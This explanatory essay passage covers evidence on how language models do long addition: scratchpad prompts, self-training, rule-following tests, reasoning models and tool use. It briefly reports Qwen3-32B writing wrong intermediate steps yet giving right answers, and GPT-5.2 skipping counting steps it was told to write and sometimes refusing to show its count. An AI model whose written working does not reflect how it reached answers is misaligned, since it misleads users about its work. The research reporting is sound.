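GPT-4 could do something similar. *Detailed Scratchpad Prompting*, an undated web post, gives a prompt with two worked sums of numbers no longer than three digits. The layout numbers every digit and pads the shorter operand with zeros. Given this prompt, GPT-4 correctly added a 14-digit number to a 19-digit one, padding the shorter number with five zeros, one at a time, although neither example had needed more than one. This single sum doesn't show how often GPT-4 would succeed.

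### A model that taught itself longer sums

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Harvard researchers Zhang and Parkes (2023) used written steps to extend a model's direct answers. They started with a 582-million-parameter version of ByT5, a Google model that reads one character at a time. They trained it on correct sums of up to six digits, both with direct answers and with a written step that shortened the problem by one digit. For 147 + 255, such a step gives 2 as the last digit and leaves 14 + 25 + 1.

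After this training, the model could apply the written step almost perfectly to seven-digit sums, but its direct answers to them were poor. It then produced its own training data:

1. It shortened a seven-digit sum by one to five digits, and after each step guessed the rest of the answer directly.
2. A majority vote among the five guesses decided the answer.
3. It solved the same sum with the operands swapped, and the procedure discarded the sum if the two answers differed.
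4. It trained on the surviving answers until it could give them directly, then moved on to eight digits.

Without the voting and the swapped operands, small errors would have entered the training data and multiplied from one round to the next. After 22 rounds, the model directly answered sums of up to 29 digits with at least 98 per cent accuracy, although it had received no correct examples longer than six digits. A 300-million-parameter version needed examples of up to eight digits and reached 24 digits.

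In these rounds, the researchers' program decided when to shorten a sum again and when to move on to longer ones. The direct answers still depended on examples of nearly the right length, even though the model had produced those examples itself. The model's final accuracy was 88 per cent at 30 digits, 52 at 32, 2 at 34 and zero from 35. The weak view predicts this steep fall at the edge of the training data. The process could continue because the written step still worked just beyond that edge.

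### Right answers from wrong steps

The most direct recent test supplied the rule and checked every line. In October 2026, Barman and colleagues gave models a recursive rule for addition, one that a model applies repeatedly to its own output. The rule keeps track of what is left of each number, the carry and the answer so far. For 147 + 255, these four values should be:

| Step | First number | Second number | Carry | Answer so far |
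|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 147 | 255 | 0 | (empty) |
| 1 | 14 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 02 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 402 |

The test used 100 random sums at each of seven lengths from 5 to 35 digits. Each model answered every sum once directly, once with ordinary written steps, and once with the supplied rule. The Qwen3 models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off.

With the rule, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 90 per cent at 5 digits to 39 per cent at 35, compared with 26 per cent for direct answers and 14 per cent for ordinary steps at that length. The rule gave it the highest score of the three prompts from 20 digits onward. For the other four models, the rule did worse than the better of the other two prompts at every length, except for Qwen3-8B at 10 digits. Llama-3.1-70B's score with the rule fell from 82 per cent to zero.

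The written lines show which steps Qwen3-32B got wrong. It removed the last digits of the two numbers correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But it got the new carry right only 49.4 per cent of the time, about what it would have scored by always writing the same value. It got the digit it added to the answer right only 14.2 per cent of the time, and it usually continued after both numbers had reached zero.

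Many of the model's final answers were right even when its written steps were wrong. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote 0 for every digit of the answer so far, and its last line implied a total of 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Of its 594 correct sums, only 28 matched the total implied by the last line. Even at five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums had every line correct.

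So Qwen3-32B mostly did not get its answers by following the rule, and presumably worked them out much as it would have when answering directly. It is unclear why the rule prompt still helped with long sums. Perhaps copying the numbers so many times gave the model more chances to process them.

Codex followed its prompt far more faithfully four years earlier. One likely reason is that its prompt made it write out the calculation for each column, whereas the lines in the newer test contain only the results. Qwen3-32B had to add the two digits and the carry without writing the calculation down, after it had already removed those digits from the numbers on the current line. If that is the reason, a more detailed layout should help.

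Other models also skip steps they have been told to write. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, told to count the 1s in a list one at a time, did not always do so and sometimes refused to show the count.

Barman and colleagues also tried training on the steps. They trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence of up to 40 was positive. Models that learned to write a running verdict after each number stayed accurate on longer sequences than models trained only on the answers, but their accuracy also eventually collapsed as the sequences grew.

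### What reasoning models write

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working, so these models do it without being given a layout. The difference in accuracy from direct answers is now large. *Even GPT-5.2 Can’t Count to Five* (2026) measured how far GPT-5.2 could go in mental multiplication before its first mistake, and concluded that one could more or less trust it with two-digit factors but not with three-digit ones. By October, GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned before answering, got all 20 of its 20-digit products right. Written working may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-6.1 Sol is also a newer model.

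Older models gained less from writing out the steps. Somani (2024) found that models like GPT-4o got only about 60 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems right without a calculator, although they seemed to have been trained to do long multiplication step by step. Dalton (2025), in *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic*, concluded from multiplication tests that reasoning models rely on heuristics and cannot apply an algorithm at arbitrary lengths. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models wrote less. The October 2026 results show that the best models can now reach at least 20 digits before anything like this happens.

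The most detailed figures on how much models write come from shorter problems. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models sums and products of one to ten digits, in base 10 and base 7. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem, of up to 10,240 tokens each.

In base 10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once in 32 attempts. This is a lenient standard, since a model that is right only one time in ten would still meet it on about 97 per cent of problems. Attempts averaged 2,702 tokens, roughly 40 times the number of digits the scratchpad layout would need for an average problem in this set (about 66). The models were therefore doing more than one pass through the school method.

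Base 7 multiplication was much harder. On average, 40 per cent of the problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-7B failed on 6 per cent of three-digit problems and 74 per cent of four-digit problems. The smallest DeepSeek model solved none with seven or more digits.

The method is the same as in base 10, and the prompt explained how to carry, but the individual steps are unfamiliar. In base 7, for example, 5 × 4 is 26. If written working succeeds only when each step resembles something in the training data, it should fail on these problems. But the token limit may also have contributed to the failures, because these attempts averaged 7,391 tokens and some probably reached the limit.

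### Is applying a written rule the same as having learned it?

People who hold the strong view can point out that almost nobody can add two 15-digit numbers without paper, yet nobody concludes from this that people don't know how to add. On this view, a model that can recite a general rule and apply it has that rule. The model's weights determine which digits to add next, what to write and when to stop, since the text on the scratchpad can't do anything by itself. Google Research's *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, a blog post about the Codex experiments, supports this view and concludes that a model with a suitable prompt can "reliably execute algorithms on out-of-distribution examples".

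On the weak view, the model writes one line after another, each much like lines it has seen before, and never handles the long sum as a whole. The text carries the result from one line to the next. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this view. When longer problems, such as adding several numbers, exceeded Codex's context, they kept only the prompt and the last completed step and let it continue. This fixed many of the unfinished problems, so Codex needed no information about the sum beyond what was in that step.

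The Codex experiments also do not show whether the model had learned addition before it read the prompt. If it had, it might have ignored the wrong digits in the examples, but it followed them and got nearly every sum wrong. This is good evidence of a general ability to follow written procedures, but weaker evidence for the forum comment's claim that predicting text teaches a model to add, because the prompt supplied the rule. Models that write their own working are a better test of that claim, although their training may have included many long worked sums.

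The weak view's account is also incomplete, because the lines get longer. A 19-digit sum begins with lines several times as long as any in the Codex prompt, and the model has to find the last digit of each number and copy the rest. Most of Codex's mistakes came in these early steps, when many digits were left. Even so, length reduced its accuracy far less than when it answered directly. Codex may have learned copying from the many long lists and copied passages in ordinary text.

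Even so, the forecast was only that a model would add 15-digit numbers given an appropriate prompt, and writing out the steps is a reasonable way to do that. The commenter's explanation needs separate evidence, because a model that has learned to track carries in text does not necessarily have a circuit that can add long numbers in a single pass. Anil and colleagues' coin-flipping experiment had already suggested this.

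### Calculators and code

A model can avoid all of this by using a calculator or running a program. What a correct answer then shows depends on which parts of the work the model did:

| Method | What finds the right digits | What adds them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model, in one pass per token | The model |
| Written working | The model, using its own text | The model |
| Mohsenvand's system | An ordinary program | The model |
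| A calculator, or a program that uses "+" | The tool | The tool |

A model using a calculator has to recognize that the problem calls for addition, copy both numbers correctly and report the result. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro with code sometimes failed at these steps on long numbers. But the tool does all the carrying, so a correct answer is not evidence for or against either scaling view.

To write a program that adds column by column, however, a model has to state the carry rule in a form that works for numbers of any length, and anyone can check the program by running it. *Detailed Scratchpad Prompting* includes a short Python function that prints the same steps as its prompt. A model that can write such a function knows the general rule in the sense that it can state it, but it might still be unable to carry out the rule itself, as Qwen3-32B was when given the rule.

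The tool can also be another copy of the same model. Zhou and colleagues gave Codex word problems with large numbers and had it pass each addition to a second copy with the algorithmic prompt. The share of problems solved rose from 27.4 to 55.8 per cent, and the share of additions done correctly rose from 61.9 to 98.4 per cent. Both copies had the same weights, so the improvement came from the prompt and from dividing up the work. However, the first copy set up fewer problems correctly, apparently because the special markers for calling the second copy interfered with its reasoning.

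Somani thinks that a calculator makes up for most of the weakness in simple arithmetic in everyday use, but that failure without one is a sign of trouble with long chains of dependent steps. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about tasks such as simplifying equations, where a model has to choose and adapt its steps and a calculator can't do the whole task.
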